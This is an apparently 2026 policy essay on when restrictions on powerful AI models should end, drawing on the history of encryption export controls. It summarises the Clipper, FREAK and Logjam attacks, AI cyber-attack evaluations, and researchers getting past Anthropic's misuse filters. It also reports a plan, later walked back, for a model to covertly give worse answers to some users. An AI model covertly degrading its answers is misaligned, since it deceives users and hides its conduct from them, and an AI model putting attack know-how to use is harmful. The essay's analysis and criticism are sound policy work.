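An appeal can settle whether one engineer should have access to a restricted model, but not whether the company still has good reason to keep other people out. A restriction that made sense when it was imposed may protect nobody months later. The people who run it may not notice, or may keep it because ending it feels riskier.

### How restrictions fail

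Restrictions fail when someone leaks or steals the secret, when others rediscover it, or when they find a substitute. Officials leaked part of the hydrogen-bomb secret by putting a weapons report on open library shelves before the *Progressive* case ended.

Rediscovery happens when outsiders work out the same thing for themselves. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, devised a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret. Four years later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the same method in Massachusetts and published it, and it became known as RSA. GCHQ did not admit to Cocks's work until December 1997, when the method had been public for 20 years and was in textbooks.

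A substitute does the same job as the restricted item without copying it. If American firms cannot sell a strong encryption program in Brazil, a Brazilian bank can use an Australian one. The American program stays out of Brazil, but the bank's messages are just as hard to read.

### The fight over encryption exports

When the State Department controlled encryption as a munition, it took the NSA's advice on whether to let a product be exported. Keeping foreign messages readable was a realistic aim when encryption came in expensive machines from a few manufacturers, but much less so once it was software anyone could copy.

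In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. A friend posted it online, and people abroad soon had copies. In 1993 customs officials began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. The investigation frightened other programmers but could not bring back the copies already abroad. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or saying why. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully send abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version and rebuilt the working program from it.

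In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried another approach: allowing strong encryption if the government could get a spare key. The NSA designed the Clipper chip to do this in telephones. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government would split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

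The chip at the other end was supposed to reject a fake block by checking a 16-bit code inside it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this code was too short. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 combinations, so a caller who kept generating random blocks would eventually find one that passed. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police would find no usable key in the block. The search took Blaze's equipment about 40 minutes on average, which was too long to wait before a phone call but acceptable for a fax or an email. No repair could have made Clipper attractive to foreign customers, who did not want telephones that the American government could unlock, and few people outside government bought it.

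The government applied a cruder rule to ordinary software exports. In 1992 it agreed to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two editions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Many Americans used the weaker edition too, because downloading the stronger one required proof of location.

Substitutes were already appearing outside the United States. Eric Young, in Australia, wrote a free version of Netscape's encryption system with full-strength keys. By June 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. American companies used such figures to argue that the rules cost them sales and did little to stop anyone from encrypting.

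The government relaxed the export controls in stages. After President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996, companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. At the end of 1998 the department dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his own encryption program added to the pressure during this period.

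From the NSA's point of view, the controls partly succeeded. For most of the 1990s, millions of people outside the United States used American software with weak keys because it came with their computers. The controls worked better on people who did not care about encryption than on people who were determined to hide something.

### The arithmetic of key length

A key is a row of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who has no better method must try them one by one.

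- A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or 1,099,511,627,776, which is about 1.1 trillion.
- A 56-bit key has 2^56 possibilities, or 72,057,594,037,927,936, which is about 72 quadrillion.

A 56-bit key has 2^16 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so trying them all takes 65,536 times as much work. A computer that tries a million keys a second would get through every 40-bit key in about 13 days and every 56-bit key in about 2,300 years. On average, the attacker finds the right key halfway through the search.

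In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from Netscape's 40-bit edition in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. That June, thousands of volunteers found a 56-bit key by linking their computers over the internet. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a single machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

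The extra 16 bits lasted only three years, because the Foundation spent more money than Doligez and designed chips that only tested keys. A forecaster in 1995 might have expected them to last 24 years, since 16 doublings take that long if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. Forecasts of when rivals will catch up can fail in the same way when someone finds a cheaper method.

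These public tests gave everyone the same evidence that keys short enough to export no longer protected messages from well-equipped criminals. Officials were slow to act on it. They took more than a year after Doligez's result to allow exports of 56-bit keys, and they stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in return only after the Foundation had broken a 56-bit key.

### The cost in 2015

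Programmers had added support for export-grade keys to web servers so that foreign browsers could connect. After 2000 nobody needed the weak keys, but the code for them stayed in millions of servers. In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft announced FREAK, an attack that exploited that code.

Suppose a customer connects to her bank over a café's wireless network that an attacker controls. The attacker changes her browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The bank's server still supports it and sends back a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys above because an attacker can factor a number instead of trying every key.) Her browser should reject such a short key, but a bug causes it to accept. Researchers could factor one in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same key for days or longer,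 so an attacker could factor it and then read the customer's password. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would still supply an export-grade key, including the one that ran the NSA's public website.

Two months later, another team described Logjam, which exploited export-grade keys in Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on a secret. The weakness was in the protocol itself, so the attack didn't need a browser bug. After a week of computing on one widely used 512-bit number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Browser makers soon blocked both attacks.

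A company can remove an AI misuse filter more cleanly than the software industry removed export-grade keys, because the filter runs on the company's own computers. An AI restriction is more likely to do lasting damage by excluding defenders who would have found and fixed flaws.

### Leaks and rivals in 2026

Outsiders may have gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few members of a private online forum got in through the account of a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. They had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and according to Fortune (2026) they still had access about two weeks after the launch. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and said it had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems. Even if the report is entirely correct, the group reached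 the running model and not its parameters. Anthropic could therefore end their access by closing the account, an option Zimmermann's friend did not have after distributing PGP.

Rival companies mattered more, because a competitor that trains its own model to find flaws has rediscovered the skill, and once it sells the model, it also supplies a substitute. OpenAI did this within weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5, released in April, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. OpenAI had its own filters and vetting, so an attacker could not simply switch from one company to the other.

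Open-weight models have no such gate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far they trail the frontier. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI described this gap as preparation time for defenders. It also found the open models cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, separately estimated a similar gap for the later GLM-5.3.

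Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models in July. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined it jointly with AISI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished once in ten tries, and the best American models succeeded six or seven times. When the testers gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, it never took full control, while the leading models did so with 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

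The next version, K3.1 Pro, closed most of that gap. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had published the model's parameters in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, so K3.1 Pro had probably caught up with both. The evidence is limited because neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network, and a simulation is easier to attack than a well-run bank.

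Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, said in April that defenders should prepare for these skills to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. OpenAI arguably had one already, and Moonshot had one a month before that period began. Two companies are not many, but the forecast now looks slightly too slow, at least for the first open-weight model.

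Export controls cannot undo this, but Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that they can still work if officials apply them at the right points.

### What the head start produced

Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave a few examples. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of fixes in one release.

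Those totals grew quickly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had been rated high or critical so far. The Glasswing figure came from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times as large.

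Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot count the partners' repairs, because firms such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own products quietly. Anthropic publishes figures for open-source projects. As of May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, or 14%. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%.

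Even if maintainers made all 629 repairs after the April launch, they averaged about 90 a month. At that pace, the 4,458 reported flaws still open would take more than four years to fix, and Anthropic had about 30,000 more possible flaws that outside experts had not yet reviewed. This estimate is rough because many reports were recent, some of the flaws are minor, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. But Moonshot took only seven months to publish a comparable model.

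The delay arises because Mythos Preview can scan a program overnight, but a volunteer still has to confirm the flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Serious flaws that the model found took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity is much harsher. He counted only 217 fixed flaws and called the result a staggering failure. His count covers only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic knows of 629 fixes. His criticism about wasted effort is better supported. When Anthropic began letting projects receive reports that no human had checked, the maintainers of curl, a tool that moves data between computers, judged that 19 of 34 published reports described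 no vulnerability. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

Garrity also noted that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could credit to Anthropic. He took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful head start would also keep the number low, since maintainers normally get time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. A bigger worry for Anthropic is that ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. Garrity thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. Some duplicates may be the same bug reported twice, but if he is right, attackers could be finding the flaws too.

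Outsiders can check some of this later. Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details, for each flaw it must keep secret. When it releases the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic has not changed them. But the hash does not show whether the flaw is serious, so for months the public has to accept the totals on trust. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none had been fixed, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

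### Whether the delay was worth it

On the favourable reading, the delay let people make repairs that they would otherwise have made under attack. Firefox users installed fixes for 271 flaws before a free model could find those flaws. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, without filters, attackers and Mozilla would have started looking for the same flaws on the same day.

On the other reading, the delay mainly kept defenders out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, said the test is whether a restriction meaningfully reduces the risk or "mainly" slows down people who are trying to make systems safer. Schneier argued in the same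 article that people could already match the model by prompting smaller ones more cleverly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards models that nobody monitors. For example, an engineer whom Anthropic turns away may download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it without any company seeing what she does.

Letting in thousands more people to scan for flaws in April would have added to the maintainers' backlog, because the shortage was of people to fix flaws. The maintainers' own lack of access is the strongest example of a harmful exclusion, because Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to write repairs. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because in June it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. The fund it announced in August is partly for repairing live flaws in widely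 used projects.

The delay therefore looks worthwhile for large firms that own their code and employ people to repair it. Open-source software benefited much less than it could have. By late October, according to Lambert (2026) in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, emergency responders were under strain amid a rush of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". He thought this might be what a working defence looks like while people patch the internet. There is no public tally of how many of that month's attacks used open-weight models.

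### How governments end secrecy

Ordinary classification is supposed to end on a date or after an event that the classifying official chose at the start, such as the end of a military operation. If the official could not choose one, *Executive Order 13526* normally sets a limit of ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Records with lasting historical value are declassified automatically at the end of their 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them.

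An agency can keep a record secret for longer only under one of nine exemptions. These cover records that would, for example, reveal a confidential source, help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, weaken American code systems or expose a current weakness in infrastructure. Most exemptions expire after 50 years, though the identities of human sources and key weapon designs can stay secret longer. To keep anything secret beyond 75 years, an agency needs special permission. Even after a record is declassified, a historian may have to wait for archivists to process the file or for another agency to check its part.

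She can request a review without waiting 25 years. If the agency has not answered within a year, she can take the request to the interagency appeals panel. The agency can decline if it reviewed the same record in the past two years.

Restricted Data has no such time limit. It stays secret until an official decides otherwise, although the Atomic Energy Act tells the Department of Energy to review the category continuously and release what it can without undue risk. A 1950 reactor report with one paragraph of Restricted Data does not open automatically in 1975, or in 2026. The rule is defensible for bomb designs, which are as dangerous now as they were then, but much harder to defend for facts that other countries have since published.

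Security researchers use far shorter deadlines. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a fix is released if that is sooner. Google's Project Zero team enforces its limit strictly. That limit will shrink to 30 days in 2028, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. These deadlines put pressure on slow companies, but they may also expose users of volunteer-maintained software before a fix is ready.

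| Restriction | What ends it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | A date or event, and 25 years for historical records | The secrecy ends, unless an exemption applies |
| Restricted Data | A decision that release carries no undue risk | The secrecy continues |
| Encryption export limits, 1992 to 2000 | New rules from the President or the agencies | The limits continued |
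| Project Zero's flaw reports | 90 days | Google publishes |
| Anthropic's restricted models | A company decision, sometimes made with the government | The restriction continues |

### Filtered versions and the November pause

Anthropic has mostly widened access by releasing filtered versions of its models. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had filters that could block their most dangerous output. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built robust enough filters and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with filters it considered adequate.

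The work may have finished that week, but Anthropic had not published a score that the filters had to reach, so nobody outside the company could tell what had changed. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative at first and would divert some legitimate security work. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within days, and the June export directive followed.

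Later versions came with better evidence. For the October tiers of the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic ran the same 50 attack tasks on Opus 5.5 at each level of access. Without approval, the filters blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as with no filters. Red Team Access, the middle tier, therefore gives a vetted testing team the model's full attacking skill on these tasks, so safety at that tier depends on choosing the right teams.

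A good filter should also have little effect on ordinary users. On a test of scientific research work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the unfiltered Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The difference came from tasks where the filters intervened. The loss is small on average, but it could be large for the few scientists whose whole field triggers the filter.

In November Anthropic stopped relying on this route for its next models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment.

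The pause shows that the company will forgo sales when it doubts its own filters. But the condition for ending it, "until the filters improve", is vague. A small improvement would technically meet it, and a cautious executive could keep saying it hadn't been met. A hospital planning its defences for 2027 needs to know which measurement the company will use to decide.

### What an expiry rule would measure

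A restriction on a model could expire by default, as ordinary classification does, ending on a set date unless the company publishes reasons to renew it. The twenty-five years used for classification would be far too long, and even the yearly renewal of invention secrecy orders is too slow when open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. A review every three months would leave time to act before they catch up.

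The company would first have to show that the restricted model can still do something that people cannot get elsewhere. AISI already compares a restricted model with the best open-weight ones by testing them on the same simulated attacks. The tests can stay secret while the results are public. By this comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro has removed much of the reason for restricting Mythos 5, though not the stronger Mythos 5.2. The comparison should also include price and convenience, since a model that needs a rack of expensive chips is a poor substitute for one that runs in a browser.

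Once a free model matches the restricted one, the company could lift the restriction in stages. It could first admit every defender who passes an identity check and keep recording what they do. Maintainers who had been waiting for access could then start work. An attacker would gain little, because he could already use the free model without leaving any records.

The rule would also need a better count of repairs. Anthropic's dashboard records a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, not when users install it. For example, Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but a home router may run the old version for ten years. A useful figure would be the share of affected machines that are safe, at least for the most serious flaws. Another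 three months of restriction may be worthwhile if that share is still rising quickly, but will not help much if it has stalled.

For a filtered public version, the company should report how many hours it takes paid experts to get past the filter and how much legitimate work the filter blocks. It should also publish how many defenders have applied for access, how many it has refused and how many are still waiting. Without these application figures, the decision to renew the restriction would not take into account the defenders it shuts out or delays.

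Biology needs a different measure, because people's bodies can't be patched the way software can. A head start in biology gives defenders time to stockpile vaccines and improve the screening of DNA orders, both of which take years. The company could reasonably renew a biological restriction for longer, but it should still have to show that vaccine makers and DNA firms are using the time.

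## Arguments for and against letting companies decide

Several prominent critics of Project Glasswing accept that Anthropic was right not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. They object that a private company made the choice alone, though some of them trust the Trump administration with it even less.

### Withholding, choosing and setting policy

Suppose a locksmith invents a tool that opens almost any lock. She is free to keep it in her safe, because nobody else is entitled to it. If she lends it to ten banks so they can improve their locks, she is also deciding that everyone else's locks will stay weak for longer. If she decides which public buildings in the next town may use it, she is doing a job that normally belongs to that town's council.

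People who argue about AI companies often treat three separate powers as one. The claim that a company may withhold its own product is modest. The claim that it may choose which defenders to protect first goes further, because that choice affects people who never dealt with the company. Hardly anyone openly claims that a company may set security policy for other countries, but a company comes close to doing so when it decides whether a foreign cybersecurity agency can use the best tool for protecting its networks.

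Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* discusses the company's limits on military use of Claude. It accepts that Anthropic has a legal right to set terms for its services, but argues that the people and their elected representatives should decide what the armed forces may do with a critical technology.

### The case for the company

One argument for letting companies decide is that restricting a new model safely takes knowledge and speed, and the developer has both. It has tested the model for months, can see how people use it, and can tighten a filter or close an account within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, defended part of this argument in his June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. He wrote that the leading companies were best placed to write good safety standards, and that any standard the administration produced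 right away might be irrelevant by September. Ball was about to join OpenAI, though he also wanted outside auditors to check the companies' work.

However, a company is a much better judge of what its model can do than of who most needs protection and which defenders should come first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out that language models do best on software like the code they were trained on, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems. An attacker who understood heart monitors could supply the missing expertise, while Anthropic's engineers might not know enough to check the devices.

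A simpler argument, from ownership, is that Anthropic built Mythos Preview and an owner may normally decline to sell, so Anthropic may withhold the model. The best reply is that need can limit ownership. For example, someone who owns the only working well in a drought may not let the neighbours die of thirst. This reply applies less well to Mythos Preview, which was never quite the only model with its capabilities. According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models, and OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks.

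Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, also warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The ownership argument therefore works as a defence of withholding a capability, but it doesn't let Anthropic choose among defenders however it likes. Once Anthropic starts giving defenders access, they can reasonably ask why some of them get it first.

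Defenders of Anthropic can also argue that somebody had to decide in April and no public body had the power or the standards to do it, so the decision fell to Anthropic. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* provides the facts for this argument, though it uses them to call for regulation. The European Union's AI Act already required developers to reduce serious risks, but officials could not enforce that duty until August, and the law did not say how much reduction was enough. California required disclosure but gave regulators no power to stop a release.

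The article also said that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. The claim now looks too strong, because in June the Commerce Department forced two newer models offline under export law that already existed in April. The legal basis was doubtful, but officials had more power in April than they had tried to use. Even if Anthropic had no choice then, necessity justifies letting it decide only until a competent public body can take over.

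Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would misuse them, so defenders needed a head start. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) opposes tight restrictions as a long-term policy, but concedes that temporary ones may have been right for the first model of its kind.

This argument compares Glasswing only with open release, but there were options in between. A week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed admitting people through identity checks and objective criteria. OpenAI was promoting a rival product, which The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* judged less capable than Mythos Preview at finding flaws. In September, when OpenAI had a much stronger model,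 it too gave the full cyber functions to a small group first. Anthropic's argument supports restricting access, but it does not show that the list had to be so short or that Anthropic should have written it.

### The case against the company

The most common objection is that people should have a say in decisions that expose them to serious harm. Anthropic's choice of partners left some systems unprotected for longer, and the people who rely on those systems had no say in it. Schneier on Security raises this objection for the users of hospitals and power grids, though it also calls Anthropic's restraint evidence of seriousness. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* extends the objection to workers in industries that no Glasswing briefing will ever include.

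Anthropic's defenders can reply that security researchers have always reported flaws privately to the software's maker, and no one expects a vote first. But a researcher usually has one flaw and one obvious person to tell, while Anthropic had thousands of flaws and a tool for finding more, and it chose which software makers to work with. A public vote on each partner would be absurd, but Anthropic could answer much of the objection by publishing a rule for choosing partners and letting outsiders comment on it.

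The Just Security article focuses more on what the next company might do. Anthropic's choices seemed reasonable, but another developer with the same model could have sold it to everyone or published its parameters. The article describes the public as "relieved—rather than protected". This is a strong argument for a legal minimum that binds every developer, but a weaker one for taking all access decisions away from developers, since a law could forbid reckless releases and still let companies be more careful than it requires.

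Other critics object that a company that profits from its own decision is a poor judge of the public interest, since restricting a model can strengthen its maker's ties with large customers. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells a $100 million shelter to chosen customers, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman was not a neutral critic, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and the $100 million that Anthropic had announced was the value of the usage credits it was offering its partners.

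The launch of Fable 5 is better evidence of mixed motives. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic said it would secretly make the model less useful to people building competing frontier models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was safety, because rivals might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. But the rule also handicapped its competitors, and a user who got a poor answer would not have known why. After protests, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it passed such requests to an older model.

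Stratechery criticizes Anthropic for sincerely believing safety reasons that also happen to suit its business. This sincerity makes the bias harder to correct. An executive who believes her own reasons has little cause to look for a less burdensome or fairer rule, unlike one who knows she is making an excuse and may expect someone to see through it.

Partners may also gain an advantage over their rivals. A large security firm that uses the best model months before a smaller competitor can find more flaws, win more clients and learn how to build products around the model. Stimson Center lists reduced competition among the drawbacks of restricted access. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, written by someone who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, warns that if Glasswing became a permanent body for the whole industry, a badly designed version could become a cartel, with competitors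 having to seek licences that Anthropic and other established companies have reason to refuse.

Anthropic can answer that it put the makers of the most widely used software first. That answer is less convincing when Anthropic admits only one of two security firms that sell the same service, because the public gains little from excluding the other. Anthropic could have met this objection in April by offering the same terms to every firm that passed the same checks. Its later tiers, which have published requirements, are much closer to this.

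*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that relying on foreign frontier models is a serious weakness in a country's security. These models are becoming part of national cyber defence, but firms in two countries make nearly all of them, and access can end within days. Most countries can't realistically build their own, because the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. At that rate, a programme that can afford a leading model today would need between 32 and 525 times as much money in five years.

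Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still result from basic failings such as unpatched systems. Downloading an open-weight model would protect a country against a sudden cut-off, but the country would still depend on a foreign company for the next version. The objection also applies to the American government, which ended foreign access in June although Anthropic wanted to continue it.

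The broadest fear is that a few companies will gain political power even though voters cannot remove their executives. If frontier models become necessary for defending a state, a firm that controls access to them can influence who stays secure. Stratechery warns of a company whose technology rivals the power of nation states. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that a model like Mythos makes some kinds of coup easier, because a smaller group can cause serious disruption. It adds that giving defenders access first reduces that danger but leaves a handful of private people deciding who can prepare.

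The events of June suggest that the fear of companies rivalling the state was premature, at least in the United States. A single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its two newest models within hours.

### Whether the state has a better claim

Most of these objections assume that an elected government could decide more legitimately. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* partly shares this assumption, arguing that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. But it calls the June directive arbitrary because officials applied no formal test or agreed threshold, and says it was hard to tell whether they were acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company they disliked. The administration then began approving GPT-5.6 customers one at a time, a method that thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access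 GPT-5.6* calls "maximally Not The Way".

Officials had a stake in the outcome too. In late April, according to The Next Web, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120. An official cited the risk of misuse and a concern that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers without slowing the service for the federal government, including the National Security Agency. Meanwhile, the White House was working on a way for more federal agencies to use the model. The government was therefore helping to decide whether others, such as a hospital waiting for access, could use a scarce service that it wanted for itself.

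Ball doubted that officials were competent to decide. In his Foundation for American Innovation essay, he wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. Senior officials had dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days of hiring him. Ball concluded that the administration did not know which safeguards would satisfy it, so it would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. This prediction was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly two weeks later.

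Critics have good reason to fear favouritism by officials more than bias at a company. A security firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. If officials reject it, they can make every American developer refuse it too, and they also control contracts, prosecutions and export licences. Ball's wider worry is narrow access itself, whoever grants it. The few who get the strongest models will probably be those who already have economic and political power, including the federal government, and the public will not be able to see how they use the models.

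The government's defenders can point out that courts, Congress and voters can correct officials, while nobody outside Anthropic could overrule its choice of partners in April. They can also argue that the current system is an early version of a better one. According to a more favourable Just Security article, the June executive order provides for a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, which a workable public regime would need.

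Elections give the state a better claim than companies to make general rules about public danger, but they give much less support to an official who picks customers under rules that voters cannot read. Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar problem in modern government, where voters' wishes pass through such a long chain of officials that they may have almost no effect on a particular decision. The choice of partners for an unpublished list is near the end of that chain, where voters have the least influence. An applicant can learn more about what she has to prove from Anthropic's public tiers, whatever their faults.

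Norwegians also cannot vote in American elections, so even a careful statute from Congress would not entitle American officials to decide how Norway protects its power stations. Those officials may block the export of a dangerous product, much as a company may refuse to sell it, but they need an ally's agreement to set the terms on which that ally may defend itself.

### Testing the decision and the decider

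According to Buchanan and Keohane, people have a reason to respect a legitimate institution's rules even when they dislike one of them, as club members do because they agreed to follow the club's rules. A poll showing that the public trusts Anthropic would not establish this kind of legitimacy, which differs from popularity. An institution can also be legitimate without being perfectly just, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can support together.

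A company is a different kind of institution from bodies such as the World Trade Organization. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (2011), by the political scientist Steven Bernstein, examines whether standards of legitimacy differ for private bodies. It proposes that legitimacy depends partly on which communities must accept an institution's authority. For Anthropic, customers who signed a contract are one such community, and the patients of a hospital it denied access to its model are arguably another. This test matters only when a company starts choosing which defenders can use its model, because a company that keeps its model to itself has no authority over anyone.

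Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate if it lacked the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. Consent adds little legitimacy when refusing would be ruinous, as when a small country accepts Anthropic's terms because it has no other defence. In April Anthropic briefed American officials, but there is no sign that it sought the agreement of the other democracies whose networks its choices affected.

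The institution must also not persist in violating basic human rights, and Glasswing easily meets that condition. The institution must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim is weaker if a practical alternative would do much better. Anthropic had a strong case on this point in the spring. Schneier on Security had complained that outsiders did not know how often the model raised false alarms. By late May, Anthropic reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated serious and had confirmed 1,587 of them (90.6%). Another 4,450 were still unchecked, but a tool with that accuracy is plainly useful. The benefit of restricting the model has shrunk since then, as rivals have caught up and maintainers have struggled to make repairs.

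Buchanan and Keohane add that an institution should act as it claims to, give outsiders the information to judge it, and let them challenge its standards. They compare an institution that withholds this information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, so the buyer may reasonably assume the worst. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many applicants it refuses, which invites the same suspicion.

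An institution with shortcomings may still count as legitimate for a while if nobody has a workable alternative, if doing without it would be very bad, and if it is able and willing to improve. Glasswing met these conditions fairly well in April, but less well by December, when other vetted programmes were running and governments had had eight months to prepare.

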